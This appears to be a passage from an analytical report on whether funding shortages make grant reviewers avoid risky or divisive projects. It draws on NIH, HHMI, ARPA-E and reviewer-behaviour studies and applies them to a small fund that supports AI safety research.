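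Stephan and Franzoni explain in a 2023 Brookings essay that the NIH has mostly responded by creating separate awards for risky research and leaving its main review system unchanged. In 2021 it made 106 such awards, equal to 1.4% of the number of standard research grants it made that year.

In this account, scarcity acts mainly by changing what applicants propose. Several scientists have argued that intense competition pushes researchers to favor work that will produce quick results. If so, shortage directly discourages long-horizon research, but this effect has not been established. Neither the budget experiment nor the two studies of NIH windfalls measured how long anyone expected to wait for results.

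The best-known evidence on patient funding concerns the terms of grants, not the number available. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports scientists over long periods and tolerates failure. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that its scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work. But the institute combines long-term support with tolerance of failure, so the comparison cannot show which one helped. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that it also does not show that NIH reviewers punish risk, since scientists may behave differently simply because the terms differ.

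### Discussion, vetoes and lone supporters

When funders can support few proposals, one negative review may be enough to keep an unusual idea from being funded. *Research Funding*, an article in favour of awarding some grants by lottery, argues that applicants can win funding despite a scientific disagreement when money is plentiful but often cannot when it is scarce. Carson and colleagues cite a study in which a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%, even when the other reviews were good. However, the scientists they studied themselves gave high and low scores roughly equal weight.

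Showing evaluators each other's scores can give negative views more weight. Lane and colleagues ran two field experiments with 369 evaluators from seven universities, who judged 97 projects competing for real awards. After scoring a project, the evaluators saw other people's scores, which the researchers had set higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Because the experiments measured changes in scores, they show caution about projects that evaluators disagree on, and those projects may or may not be novel.

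Two other studies that Wang summarises suggest that discussion changes few decisions. In one, two panels each discussed the same 65 proposals, and afterwards they agreed with each other no more than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. In the other, which covered more panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often below it than above it.

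Some funders have tried to protect projects that have one strong supporter. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal. Published research on the scheme uses interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk, so it does not show whether the chosen projects turned out better.

Wang tested the reasoning behind such "golden tickets" on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, extra papers chosen by average score would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually keen. Choosing by one keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

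This raises doubts about the Fund's habit of backing projects that one manager loved, particularly because the papers come from a neighbouring field. But an enthusiastic conference reviewer loses nothing by giving a high score, while a manager who argues for a grant uses up colleagues' patience and the Fund's money. The reviewers also read finished papers, and a citation count would undervalue work whose benefit is decades away.

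At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government funding agency, individual programme directors choose projects after reading the reviews. Wang cites research showing that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, with no significant drop in short-term performance.

### The fall in NIH awards since 2025

The NIH is now going through its own shortage. The number of researchers winning R01 grants, its standard award for independent scientists, fell 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from AONL, an association of nursing leaders. The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, reports in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) that awards of every main type fell again in 2026.

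The cause was a government instruction to NIH to pay for more multi-year grants in a single lump sum, not a smaller budget. NIH (2026) reported that spending on research project grants rose by 3% in 2025. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year would normally take $500,000 from the first year's budget. Paid in advance, it takes $2.5 million, enough to start five such grants under the old system. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg 2026) examines how this change affects applicants' chances.

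Newcomers did not obviously suffer more than established investigators. Success rates fell by about a quarter for both groups, from 26% to 19% for people within ten years of their degree and from 27% to 20% for established investigators. If reviewers had started to favor familiar names, the gap between the two rates should have widened, but it stayed at one percentage point.

No one yet knows whether the surviving projects are less risky, and it will be hard to find out. NIH (2025) announced in November that its institutes would stop relying on score cut-offs and weigh other considerations as well. Changes in political priorities, slow payments and a government shutdown affected the same two years. If the 2025 grants turn out to include fewer unusual projects, any of these could be responsible. The Fund's change of chair complicates its own record in a similar way.

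### How far the findings apply to the Fund

An NIH panel has about twenty members, and the average NIH project grant was more than $580,000 in 2021. The investigators Azoulay and Greenblatt studied had typically finished training almost 19 years earlier and published 56 papers. The Fund usually had one to three people score an application, made grants of about $38,000, and supported many people who had published nothing. It could also tell donors openly that many of its grants would fail, whereas a public agency must defend its failures to a legislature.

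Most of these differences should have made the Fund less cautious than the NIH. Because so few people voted, an unusual project was less likely to come before someone who disliked it. A failed stipend also cost little. An NIH reviewer worried about risk can choose an experienced applicant instead, but the Fund had few of them to choose from, so the NIH's larger penalty for newcomers may not have carried over.

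Relying on few evaluators also makes funding decisions depend more on chance. In an Australian study that Wang describes, 59% of 620 successful grant applications would have been rejected under some other selection of reviewers. Chance probably mattered even more at the Fund, where a single manager did most of the reading. The effect that Lane and colleagues found could also have occurred there, since managers could read the first evaluator's assessment before giving their own scores, and one doubtful write-up might have discouraged the rest.

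Carson and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to back a divisive project the closer it was to their own research. Those furthest from a project's subject showed almost no preference for projects that divided opinion. Several of the Fund's managers worked in AI safety and knew its experimental side well, but even they could find agent foundations hard to follow. They may therefore have been less willing to back divisive theoretical projects.

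ARPA-E is probably the closest match to the Fund, because individuals there make the decisions and have a mandate to take risks. Its directors tend to favor divisive proposals, which suggests that the Fund's managers could have continued to favor them during the shortfall. But the ARPA-E research does not compare well-funded years with years of shortage, so it cannot show whether the directors would still favor such proposals after a budget cut.

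Carson's experiment involved a cut, and the Fund faced a similar choice when it put grants on hold in July 2023. If a shortage makes people drop divisive projects they had meant to fund, it was most likely to happen then. However, the managers relied on scores they had already given, while the scientists in the experiment chose again from the whole list. The managers therefore had less opportunity to reconsider the risks.
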